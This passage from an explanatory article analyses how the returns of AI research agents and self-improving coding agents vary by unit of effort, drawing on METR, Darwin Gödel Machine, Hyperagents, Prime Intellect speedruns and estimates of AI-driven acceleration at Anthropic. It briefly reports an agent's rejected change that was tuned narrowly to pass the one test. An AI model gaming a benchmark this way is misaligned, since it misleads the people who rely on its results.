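The cost of human labour also depends on where the work started. The first records cost about $200 per 1%, because contributors were mostly applying ideas other researchers had already developed. METR's $2,500 figure covers the later records, from January 2025 onwards. Over that period, the cost per 1% stayed surprisingly steady while the training time fell by more than half, though METR doubts this would hold over a wider range.

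#### What the agents achieved

METR ran six models as autonomous agents, starting from record 78, which took 85.56 seconds to train. Each run lasted up to five days and cost up to $10,000. The agents had continuous access to 32 chips and could run experiments in parallel. Experiments accounted for about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so counting tokens would have left out most of the spending.

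METR checked the agents' scores by re-running, at least 40 times each, all solutions with a claimed improvement and the three best intermediate solutions for each $500 spent. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, whose apparent gains were only noise, had an expenditure horizon of zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest and sped up training by about 1.5%. GPT-5.5 was second, with a horizon of $2,300 and a speedup of about 1%.

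These gains were about what people achieve with one or two records. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's improvement and half of GPT-5.5's, which would reduce them to about 0.9% and 0.5%. The maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". One rejected change froze part of the model once training had almost reached the target, a trick tuned closely to this one test.

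#### How the horizon depends on the human cost

METR recalculated the horizons for lower and higher human costs. Each gain in the table is the horizon divided by the assumed cost of a 1% improvement.

| Human cost per 1% | Opus 4.8: horizon | Opus 4.8: gain at the horizon | GPT-5.5: horizon | GPT-5.5: gain at the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.3% | $2,300 | 0.9% |
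| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.4% | $9,400 | 0.9% |

For Opus 4.8, a tenfold rise in the assumed human cost makes the horizon 120 times as long. The ranking of the two models also reverses when the human cost is $1,000. METR argues that the gain at the horizon should be more stable than the horizon. This is true between $2,500 and $10,000, where the agents had almost stopped improving, but not between $1,000 and $2,500, where the gain for Opus 4.8 rises elevenfold.

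The $14,400 horizon is also larger than the $10,000 limit on each run. It is presumably based on the assumption that Opus 4.8 would have stayed at its final score while a person with the same budget caught up.

An expenditure horizon is a poor guide to when to stop paying for an agent, because it compares average returns. Suppose an agent improves a program by 1% for the first $500 but needs another $2,500 to reach 1.2%, while people need $2,500 for each 1%. The horizon is $3,000, since a person with that budget would also reach 1.2%. But the agent's last $2,500 bought only 0.2%, for which a person would need $500. The best plan is to stop the agent after $500 and give the rest of the work to people. METR calls the money such a plan saves the cost saving. Here it is $2,000, because people would have needed $2,500 for the 1% that the agent achieved with $500.

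#### Limits of the method

METR acknowledges that its setup was inefficient, since the agents had so many chips that they probably ran wasteful experiments. It also measured only agents working alone, although a person working with an agent might do better than either alone. The method works best where progress comes in many small steps, because rare breakthroughs make both curves hard to estimate.

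Earlier work by agents can shorten the horizon, as the apple-picking model implies, and the program at record 78 already contained several changes made by agents. If runs start from an older record instead, newer models may have memorized the improvements that followed. METR found signs of this in runs that started from record 12 and did not use those runs as evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose whether they train their models on the speedrun.

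The technology news site The Decoder pointed out that the results do not include the newer models Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. If an agent's curve stayed above the human one, the agent would have no finite horizon, so METR suggests instead reporting its cost per 1% improvement, in the same way as the human cost.

### Cost per human-equivalent hour

Dividing an agent's cost by the time a human needs for the same task gives an hourly cost to compare with a wage. Ord calculated this from METR's chart by dividing the budget an agent needs to reach a given time horizon by that horizon. A person cost about $120 an hour, while the agents at their cheapest ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for OpenAI's o3.

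The cost per hour rose steeply as each agent approached the limit of its abilities. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour at a horizon of 45 minutes and $120 an hour at two hours. At its full horizon of 1.5 hours, o3 cost $350 an hour, almost three times the human wage. *Expenditure on Agents* (Cunningham, 2026) describes a similar pattern, in which agents solve many problems cheaply and then quickly stop making progress. Agents can therefore be far cheaper than people on most of the tasks they can do, but spending more on them brings little further progress.

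Ord calls the budget with the lowest cost per hour an agent's "sweet spot" and describes it as the point where diminishing marginal returns set in. Strictly, on an S-shaped curve they set in earlier, because the cost per hour is lowest only once the marginal return has fallen to the average return.

Ord warned that the dollar costs for some OpenAI models might be several times too high, because METR had estimated them from the prices of the older o1. The method can also overstate the cost of a typical task. It divides the budget by the horizon, but a larger budget may lengthen the horizon by paying for successes on much longer tasks, and those tasks then set the budget. Ord's finding that hourly costs were rising as agents improved is therefore weaker evidence than the pattern within each agent's curve.

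### How prices and wages bend the curve

The return per dollar equals the return per token divided by the price of a token. If an agent gains 10 points with 20 million tokens at $5 per million, it gains 0.1 points per dollar. If the same agent repeats the run after the price drops to $2, it gains 0.25 points per dollar, although it has become no better at improving itself.

A falling token price can therefore reverse the trend. In the invented run, the gain shrinks by 20% from one iteration to the next while token use grows by 50%. If the token price fell by more than 47% at each step, the cost per iteration would shrink faster than the gain, and the return per dollar would rise. Prices do not fall that quickly within a 55-hour run, but falling prices can distort a comparison between model generations, where each step takes months.

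The remedy is to apply one price list to the whole record, as economists do when they adjust for inflation. The choice of list can still matter if relative prices change. Suppose one version of an agent uses 10 extra chip-hours, while another uses 10 million extra tokens to plan its experiments more carefully. At $2.50 per chip-hour and $5 per million tokens, the extra chip-hours cost $25 and the extra tokens cost $50. If the token price falls to $1 per million and the chip-hour price stays the same, the extra tokens cost $10 and the second version is cheaper.

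Chip rental may matter more than token prices when a run includes large experiments. If experiments make up 80% of the cost, roughly their share in METR's runs, halving the price of tokens lowers the total by only 10%.

Whether the cost of AI rises or falls also depends on what one holds fixed. In its note on measures of ability, METR cites a finding by Gundlach and colleagues that a fixed level of performance gets much cheaper over time, while the best available performance keeps getting more expensive. A team's dollar costs for the same number of tokens may fall if it keeps using the same model and rise if it always switches to the best one.

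Wages affect any measure that compares agents with people. METR's $150 an hour corresponds to a salary of $300,000, which it considers reasonable for a junior AI researcher. At twice that wage, a 1% improvement would cost about $5,000. Based on METR's figures, the horizon of Opus 4.8 would then rise from $3,300 to between $6,600 and $7,200 without any change in the agent. The original $3,300 would buy 11 hours of labour instead of 22.

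Halving the agent's own costs would have much less effect. Opus 4.8's curve is so flat near the crossing that its horizon would rise from $3,300 to at most $3,600. A longer expenditure horizon is therefore evidence of a better agent only if the comparison uses the same wage throughout.

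## Re-plotting published agent runs in several units

Few self-improvement runs have been published with enough data to convert their effort from one unit to another. The table covers the main runs from *Darwin Gödel Machine*, *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* and *Hyperagents*. The *Hyperagents* scores are medians of five runs, and the paper-review and robot-reward scores come from the same runs.

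| Run and test | Start | End | Iterations | Tokens | Dollars | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% | 80 | not reported | about 22,000 | about 336 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% | 80 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent, SWE-bench | 17% | 51% (peak 53%) | 15 | no total reported | about 7,000 | not reported |
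| Hyperagents, paper review | 0% | 71.0% | 100 | about 83.6 million for both tests | not reported | not reported |
| Hyperagents, robot rewards | 0.060 | 0.372 | 100 | (same runs as above) | not reported | not reported |
| Hyperagents, Polyglot | 8.4% | 26.7% | 80 | not reported | not reported | not reported |

No run has a figure in every column, and only the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run has both a cost and a duration. It gained 30 points, which is 0.38 points per iteration, 1.4 points per $1,000, or 0.09 points per hour.

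The Self-Improving Coding Agent gained up to 36 points for $7,000, or about 5 points per $1,000. Its tests differed from the Darwin Gödel Machine's, so its much higher gain per dollar doesn't necessarily mean better value. Robeyns and colleagues used 50 SWE-bench tasks and stopped the agent after five minutes on each, while the Darwin Gödel Machine's best versions attempted 200. The $7,000 also paid for tests on three other benchmarks.

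Both runs relied mainly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and later systems score far higher. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Liu et al., 2026) reports 78.3% on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 93.3% on Polyglot with the newer model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A better model may account for much of the difference, so the scores alone don't show that the newer method gets more from each unit of effort.

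### When the gains came

The Darwin Gödel Machine was still improving late in its run. Its best agent on SWE-bench descends from a version produced at iteration 56, so that agent appeared in the last 24 of the run's 80 iterations.

The Self-Improving Coding Agent made more than half of its total gain on SWE-bench in the first quarter of the run. Its score rose from 17% to 38% in the first four iterations, then to 47% at iteration 9 and 53% at iteration 14.

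In *Hyperagents*, the initial agent scored zero on both paper review and olympiad grading because its answers were in the wrong format. Paper review means predicting whether a conference accepted or rejected a paper, so random guesses in the right format would be correct about half the time. Fixing the format alone could have added as many as 50 of the 71 points.

According to notes the agents saved during one of these runs, version 55 had an accuracy of 63% on paper review, version 64 had 61%, and version 66 dropped to 52% after an overcorrection. That run had apparently made most of its progress by the halfway point.

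An average return cannot show any of this, because it uses only the start and end of a run. *Hyperagents* gained an average of 0.71 points per iteration on paper review, and the average would have been the same if the whole gain had come in the first ten iterations or the last ten. Detecting a change in the return requires the score and the effort spent so far for at least one intermediate point.

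### Staged testing makes later iterations dearer

The token estimate for *Hyperagents* has no such intermediate points. Zhang and colleagues estimated that 100 iterations took about 33 million tokens for self-modification. For testing, they took the tokens needed to test one version (0.5 million for paper review and 0.006 million for robot rewards) and multiplied by 100 to get 50.6 million. This assigns the same 0.836 million tokens to every iteration, so a graph of the score against estimated tokens would have exactly the same shape as a graph against iterations.

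The actual token use must have varied, because the system tested its versions in stages. Each version began with 10 of the 100 papers and three of the six robot trials. If it failed completely on either, it skipped the rest of both tests, so testing it took about 53,000 tokens instead of 506,000. At the estimated number of tokens per task, testing a whole run would have taken between 5.3 million tokens, if every version failed, and 50.6 million, if every version passed. The total would then be between 38 million and 84 million.

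The number of tokens per task is uncertain too. Half a million tokens for 100 papers is only 5,000 per paper, which seems low for reading the full text. The robot trials account for barely 1% of the testing tokens, but that share excludes the computation used to train the simulated robots. The total also combines tokens from different models, since Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote the changes and GPT-4o reviewed the papers.

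The Polyglot runs show how much staged testing can increase the effort spent on later iterations. A version had to solve at least five of 10 tasks before it could attempt another 50. If the 10 tasks are typical of the rest, a version that solves 14% of tasks, the score at the start of the *Hyperagents* coding runs, has less than a 1% chance of passing. A version that solves 34%, the score at the end, has a 23% chance.

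A full Polyglot test takes about 0.89 million tokens, and the first 10 tasks take about 0.15 million. The expected number of tokens needed to test a version therefore roughly doubles over the run, from 0.15 million to 0.32 million. If writing each change takes another 0.33 million tokens, as in the paper-review runs, the total per iteration rises by about a third. By the reversal condition, the gain per iteration would also have to rise by about a third to keep the return per token constant.

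The effect is larger for the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of a 60-task test at $350. At that rate, a broken version that stops after 10 tasks costs about $58 to test, and a strong one that attempts 200 costs about $1,170. The run started at 20%, and a version needed 40% to qualify for the 200-task test, so the most expensive tests could not begin until the score had doubled.

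The higher-scoring agents also cost more per task than the original, according to Zhang and colleagues, although some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones. The best SWE-bench agent, for example, can try a task up to three times if its earlier attempts changed no source files. For both reasons, the return per dollar probably fell faster, or rose more slowly, than the return per iteration.

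### Comparison with a fixed improver

To test whether self-improvement helps, Zhang and colleagues also ran the Darwin Gödel Machine with a fixed improver. The original agent wrote every change, even when the archive contained better agents. New versions could still build on earlier ones.

| Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench | Self-improving | Fixed improver |
|---|---|---|
| Final score | 50.0% | 39.0% |
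| Gain from 20.0% (points) | 30 | 19 |
| Versions that could still edit code | 51.3% | 32.5% |
| Estimated cost | $22,000 | $10,000 |
| Points per iteration | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Points per $1,000 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

The self-improving system gained more per iteration but less per dollar than the fixed improver. The same number of iterations did not mean the same effort, since one run cost more than twice as much as the other.

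The self-improving run cost more partly because it produced better agents, which the staged tests evaluated on more tasks. In 80 iterations, the self-improving system produced about 41 versions that could still edit code, and the fixed improver produced about 26. Each of the 15 additional versions attempted 50 more tasks, at roughly $290 per version, which explains about $4,400 of the $12,000 difference. Longer tests and agents that used more tokens per task probably account for much of the rest.

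Zhang and colleagues argue that a method that keeps improving is preferable to a cheaper one that stagnates. They report that the fixed improver made progress early and then slowed quickly. If its curve had flattened, another $12,000 would not have closed the 11-point gap. But the returns per dollar in the table do not test this argument, because they compare a $22,000 run with a $10,000 run. A fair comparison needs the self-improving system's score after its first $10,000, which the paper does not report. If that score was above 39%, the self-improving system was also the better value at that budget.

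The SWE-bench result comes from one run of each system, so chance may account for some of the gap. Chance is a less likely explanation on Polyglot. The self-improving system reached 38.0% on the 50-task subset and the fixed improver reached 28.0%, and three Polyglot runs of the self-improving system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

*Hyperagents* includes a similar comparison over 100 iterations. With a fixed improver, the median score stayed at 0.0 on paper review and reached 0.213 on robot rewards, while the full system reached 0.710 and 0.372, respectively. Zhang and colleagues do not report separate token totals. The fixed improver probably used fewer tokens, because versions that had not learned the paper-review format could not pass the first stage.

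At the extreme, if every version with the fixed improver failed and every version of the full system passed, the full system would have used 2.2 times as many tokens. This wouldn't change the ranking on paper review, where the fixed improver gained nothing and so had zero return in any unit. But on robot rewards, the full system gained only about twice as much as the fixed improver, so the two could have had similar average returns per token.

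### One run in four units

The Self-Improving Coding Agent is the best candidate for re-plotting, because Robeyns and colleagues published the average cost, time and tokens per test problem for every version. Each version faced the same problems, so these averages show how the effort of testing changed during the run. They leave out the effort of writing each change, which took the agent about an hour.

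The next table groups the 15 iterations into blocks of five. The gain is how much the best SWE-bench score so far rose during the block. The effort columns show the sum of the five versions' averages per test problem.

| Iterations | Gain (points) | Dollars | Minutes | Tokens (millions) | Points per dollar | Points per minute | Points per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 21 | 10.87 | 11.4 | 1.28 | 1.93 | 1.84 | 16.4 |
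| 6–10 | 9 | 10.19 | 10.5 | 1.23 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 7.3 |
| 11–15 | 6 | 9.39 | 9.6 | 1.37 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 4.4 |

The returns are per dollar, minute or million tokens spent on each problem, so the actual returns are these figures divided by the number of problems. That number is the same in every row, so it doesn't affect the trend.

The run decelerates in every unit. From the first block to the last, the return per iteration falls by 71%, the return per dollar by 67%, the return per minute by 66% and the return per token by 73%. These declines are similar because the agent did not use staged testing, so every version took the full test at a similar cost. Between the first two blocks, the cost fell by 6%, but it would have had to fall by more than half to keep the return per dollar level.

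The choice of score makes more difference than the choice of unit. The run also tested the agent on file editing, finding definitions in code, and LiveCodeBench, a set of competition-style programming problems. Averaged over all four benchmarks, the best score so far rises by 3.0 points in the first block, 7.3 in the second and 3.3 in the third, so improvement speeds up and then slows down, again in all four units.

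Neither pattern is certain. A SWE-bench score on 50 tasks has a standard error of about 7 points, which is larger than the last block's gain of 6 points. The agent's score also dropped from 44% to 27% at iteration 13 before reaching 53% at iteration 14.

The agent's own objective would be a poor substitute for these scores because, as noted earlier, it rewards low cost and speed as well as performance. With p as the benchmark score, c as the cost of a problem and t as the time it takes, the formula is

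U = 0.5p + 0.25(1 − c/$10) + 0.25(1 − t/300 s)

with the cost capped at $10 and the time at 300 seconds. An attempt that runs out of time keeps only half its value. Between the original agent and the last version, the average score over the four benchmarks rose from 49.8% to 63.3%, the cost per problem fell from $1.91 to $1.70, and the time fell from 130 to 115 seconds. Ignoring the penalty for running out of time, U rises from about 0.59 to 0.68, and roughly a fifth of that increase comes from lower cost and shorter time.

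Even accuracy partly measures speed in this run, because an agent that edits files faster can finish more tasks within the five-minute limit. Robeyns and colleagues attribute much of the early improvement to faster and cheaper file editing. With a longer limit, the original agent would probably have scored higher and the gain would have been smaller.

A similar analysis may be possible for *Hyperagents*, since Zhang and colleagues have released all its experiment logs. According to documentation hosted by Mintlify, each run stores a folder for every generation, with its logs, code changes and test results. Anyone re-plotting a run could count the tasks each version attempted and use that to estimate the testing cost of each iteration, instead of treating it as constant.

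### The Prime Intellect speedruns

In August 2026, Prime Intellect, a company that provides computing and tools for AI training, published a larger experiment with much newer models. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs by 18 models on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun and reports each run's effort in several units.

The agents in this experiment improve a training recipe, not themselves. A better recipe doesn't make the agent any better at finding the next one, so these runs cannot test whether self-improvement compounds. But they involve the same cycle of proposing, testing and keeping changes as self-improvement does, and the same choice between units of effort.

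METR's version of the speedrun measured training time, while this one counts training steps. In each step, the small language model processes a batch of text and updates its parameters. The agents started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps to reach a fixed standard, and the best human result was 2,600 steps. Each agent had a machine with eight H200 chips and no internet access. To claim a record, an agent had to train the model eight times with an average result slightly better than the standard, so a recipe was very unlikely to pass by luck.

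Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists the best run for each combination of model and harness. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 went furthest, reaching 2,726 steps and closing 82% of the gap to the human record. It cut 280 steps in the first 24 hours and 284 in the next 7.7 days, so its return fell from 280 steps per day to an average of 37. The later gain was slightly larger as a share of the remaining steps, at 9.4% compared with 8.5%, but it took almost eight times as long, so measuring proportionally hardly changes the result.

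Nearly all the other runs that lasted well beyond a day also slowed down. GPT-5.6 Sol cut 130 steps on the first day and an average of 23 a day after that. Qwen3.8 Max was the exception, cutting 65 steps on the first day and 105 more in the next 0.9 days. That run was still in progress when Prime Intellect published the figures, so it may have slowed down later.

### The average-return trap

The next table compares five of the runs by their average returns. The last three columns show the total steps cut divided by the effort spent over the whole run.

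| Model | Steps cut in first 24 hours | Steps cut in total | Days | Steps per day | Steps per million total tokens | Steps per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 280 | 564 | 8.7 | 65 | 0.7 | 513 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 245 | 370 | 2.9 | 128 | 2.0 | 536 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 130 | 248 | 6.1 | 41 | 0.09 | 113 |
| Grok 4.5 | 130 | 170 | 2.7 | 63 | 3.7 | 442 |
| GPT-5.5 | 56 | 56 | 1.1 | 51 | 0.8 | 727 |

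Fable 5 was ahead of Claude Opus 5 after 24 hours, but it kept going for another week, which is the main reason its average is lower. On average, Claude Opus 5 appears to be about twice as productive per day and almost three times as productive per token. If Fable 5 had stopped after the first day, it would have averaged 280 steps per day, more than four times the figure in the table, but it would have ended with a much worse recipe.

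This happens whenever returns diminish. If A is the average return after total effort E, and R is the marginal return at that point, then

dA/dE = (R − A)/E

The average return per unit of effort falls whenever the next unit adds less than the average so far. A long run with diminishing returns will therefore have a lower average than the same run cut short, even if the extra effort was worthwhile.

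Prime Intellect's procedure makes the problem worse. The company launched at least three runs for most models, compared them after about 24 hours and continued the best one if it looked promising. The most successful agents therefore tended to run the longest, which lowered their average returns. Conversely, GPT-5.5 has the highest return per output token of all the listed runs because it wrote just 77,000 tokens in a little over a day, although it closed only 8% of the gap to the human record.

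The last two columns also show how much the comparison depends on which tokens are counted. Opus 5 leads Fable 5 by 2.0 steps to 0.7 per million total tokens, but only by 536 to 513 per million output tokens. The second gap is within rounding error, because Prime Intellect rounds Fable 5's output token count to 1.1 million. If the exact count were 1.05 million, Fable 5 would roughly match Opus 5, at 537 steps per million.

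The gap in total tokens comes from input tokens. Fable 5 used about 730 input tokens for every output token, while Opus 5 used about 260. Much of the input was probably the agents' own history, but Prime Intellect's table does not separate cached from fresh tokens, so it cannot be used to tell which model was cheaper to run.

### Comparisons at equal budgets

Comparing runs at equal effort avoids this problem. Prime Intellect did this for hours, experiments and output tokens, using the best record each run had reached within the budget. Fable 5 and Opus 5 led in all three units. Replacing hours with experiments barely changed the order of the models, and Prime Intellect concluded that the number of experiments they ran did not fully explain the gap between the models.

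The totals for the whole runs help explain why the order was so stable. All agents trained the same small model on the same kind of machine and completed between about 93 and 191 experiments a day, so the number of experiments per hour differs between runs by at most about a factor of two. Every machine had eight chips, so measuring in reserved chip-hours would give exactly the same order as measuring in hours.

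Tokens could change the order much more, because output tokens per day ranged from about 70,000 for GPT-5.5 to 1.5 million for Muse Spark 1.2, a factor of more than 20. The same two models still lead at equal output tokens. This is stronger evidence than their lead in both hours and experiments, which are nearly the same measure here.

The amount of work in an experiment also varies. Agents often trained a recipe once to see if it looked promising, but needed eight training runs to claim a record. Prime Intellect reports that the stronger models tested borderline results three times and did all eight runs only when the result seemed likely to hold up. Some agents also found they could compare two recipes more precisely by using the same random starting conditions for both, which let them learn more from the same amount of training.

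Random variation between runs is a more serious limitation. Two runs of the same model with the same harness typically differed by about 54 steps after 24 hours, 43 after 100 experiments and 40 after 300,000 output tokens. After 24 hours, Fable 5 led Opus 5 by 35 steps, so their order could easily change in another pair of runs. Opus 5 led the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, by 55 steps, about the usual difference between two runs of one model. The best of several runs varies less than a single run, but using it favours models that had more attempts.

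Prime Intellect's comparison does not cover total tokens or dollars, and the order might be different in those units. Grok 4.5 cut 170 steps with 46 million total tokens. Fable 5 averaged 92 million a day, so it would have used that many in about half a day. Its record at that point would show whether it was also ahead at equal total tokens. The whole-run averages of 3.7 steps per million tokens for Grok 4.5 and 0.7 for Fable 5 cannot show this, because Fable 5 went on to use another 750 million tokens on improvements that Grok 4.5 never reached.

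## Measuring a whole AI company instead of one agent

An AI company has no equivalent of an agent's log, which numbers each iteration and often records its cost. The company's researchers, agents and chips all contribute to the next model, and it usually adds to all of them at once. Whether its research is accelerating relative to effort depends on which of these inputs we count as effort.

### The growth model

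Economists who study innovation often assume that each advance makes the next one harder to find, and forecasters apply the same idea to AI. Let A be the efficiency of a company's software, meaning the capability it gets from a given amount of compute, and let R be its research effort per year. In suitable units, A grows at the proportional rate

A′/A = R^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how strongly extra effort speeds up progress. Doubling R doubles the growth rate if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5. λ could be below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work, for instance. The exponent β measures how quickly progress gets harder as efficiency rises.

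If effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates, the right-hand side must stay constant. The growth rate of R times λ then equals the growth rate of A times β, so

r = λ/β = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of R)

In this case, cumulative effort grows at the same rate as yearly effort, so the returns parameter r is the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative effort doubles. In the terms used for single runs, efficiency is accelerating relative to effort if r is above 1 and decelerating if r is below 1.

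The threshold of 1 matters most if AI does all the research. Effort then rises in proportion to efficiency, and the growth rate becomes A^(λ−β). If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, r is 2 and each doubling of efficiency takes 29% less time than the one before. If λ is still 1 but β is 2, r is 0.5 and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

### One company on both sides of the threshold

Suppose a company's efficiency triples every year, while its number of researchers grows 1.5-fold and its compute for experiments grows fourfold. Dividing the logarithm of the efficiency growth factor by the logarithm of the input growth factor gives r, which is about 2.7 (ln 3 / ln 1.5) if the input is researchers and about 0.8 (ln 3 / ln 4) if it is compute.

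| Input counted as effort (invented data) | Growth per year | r |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 1.5-fold | 2.7 |
| Researchers and compute, equally weighted | 2.4-fold | 1.2 |
| Compute for experiments | 4-fold | 0.8 |

The first figure attributes all progress to researchers and the last attributes it all to chips, although both inputs contributed. The middle row combines the two in a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economic formula that raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. Both powers are 0.5 here, so effort is the square root of the product of researchers and compute.

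The combined figure alone doesn't show whether AI could accelerate its own progress on a fixed number of chips. More efficient AI would increase labour but not chips, so only the labour half of combined effort would grow. That reduces the figure to 1.2 × 0.5, or about 0.6, well below the threshold of 1. With these growth rates, labour would need a weight of more than two-thirds to bring it above 1. But better software may also let experiments run on less compute, which has the same effect as adding chips. If the compute needed per experiment fell exactly in step with efficiency gains, the full 1.2 would apply.

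### Published estimates

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, surveyed ways to estimate such models, from dividing growth rates to Bayesian statistics. They tried the methods on cases that included software, and estimated r at somewhat below 1 for the chess program Stockfish. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, were more optimistic. They argued from data on past research effort and AI algorithms that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns even without more chips, and discussed a shortage of compute for experiments as a separate obstacle. That separation matters a great deal in the invented example, because an r based on researchers alone includes gains that growing compute helped to produce.

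Data is another input, and neither headcount nor chip-hours measure it. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of each year's published training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, to separate the effects of recipe and text. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient.

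If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 1.9-fold a year in total but only 1.2-fold from recipes. For a research community that grew 1.5-fold a year, r would be about 1.6 if the researchers are credited with the gains from data and 0.5 if they aren't. These experiments used far less compute than a leading company's models, so the proportions may differ at full scale.

### Can labour replace compute?

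The Cobb-Douglas function assumes that extra labour can always make up for a shortage of chips, though less and less effectively. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces another, and in a Cobb-Douglas function it is 1. Suppose labour and compute have equal weights and a company multiplies its labour by ten with no new chips. Its combined effort rises 3.2-fold if the elasticity is 1 and 4.3-fold if it is 2. If the elasticity is 0.5, effort rises only 1.8-fold, and no amount of labour could more than double it.

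*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, 2025) estimates this elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In its baseline model, compute and labour substitute easily for each other. A second model accounts for the growing size of experiments at the scale of the best current models, and it finds that the two inputs are complements, so a shortage of one limits the value of the other. The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether compute is measured in chip-hours or as a share of a full-scale experiment.

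### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR studied a single company from the inside in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a multiple close to 1.3 or 3.

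The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks. METR estimated that AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes METR as saying that progress on benchmarks over the past year was about equal to that of the two years before it.

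The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that it covers errors in each model's score, but not the choice of models or assumptions about task difficulty. Different assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

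A single large jump can also look like a lasting acceleration. Claude Mythos, for example, belongs to a larger model family than Anthropic's earlier models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once at Mythos and then continued at the same rate. The unreleased models that METR added make that reading much harder to defend. But dprkay (2026), a forum user, thought the data also fitted a jump combined with faster progress, and in *dprkay's Shortform* redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one.

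#### What caused the acceleration

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and that other factors had played a large part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Steady growth in training compute may still have contributed to progress in both periods.

The interviews gave mixed evidence about the cause. Brinsa describes one researcher who said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI had let them try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. If hiring did contribute, progress per researcher rose by less than progress per year.

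Most of the evidence for the 80% estimate remains private. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and METR states that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic explained that these details could help other developers go faster. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks among the removed material. An outsider would need these to calculate r, so the public can check how fast a benchmark score rose but not how much effort it took.

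Anthropic's safety policy measures progress against calendar time. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the policy's threshold as progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The speed-up must also be plausibly due to AI automating research rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs. A company could therefore meet the threshold even if each unit of its research effort yielded less than before.

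Small differences in the estimate matter for this threshold. In an August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of that report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

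### Why doubled progress implies more than doubled labour

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argued that AI must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. The argument starts from effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. Researchers improve only the software. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, all of the extra progress has to come from software.

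If software previously accounted for half of the growth in effective compute, software progress must become three times as fast for total growth to double. If software accounted for two-thirds, its progress must become 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.

Labour is also only one input to software research, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. If labour and compute have equal weights in a Cobb-Douglas function and compute stays fixed, making software progress 2 to 3 times faster requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

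In the growth model, a one-time increase in effort speeds up progress only for a while, because the easiest remaining improvements run out sooner. With a constant r, efficiency can keep growing at twice its old rate only if effort also keeps growing at twice its old rate. The number of human staff still grows at roughly the old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep increasing. After allowing for several months of faster progress, Cotra estimated a labour uplift of about 10, with wide uncertainty.

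Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calls this uplift serial labour acceleration in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. A fourfold acceleration means that the company would be just as well off without its AI systems if each employee did four hours of work in every hour. That is worth more than having four times as many employees, who would have to coordinate and often wait for each other's results.

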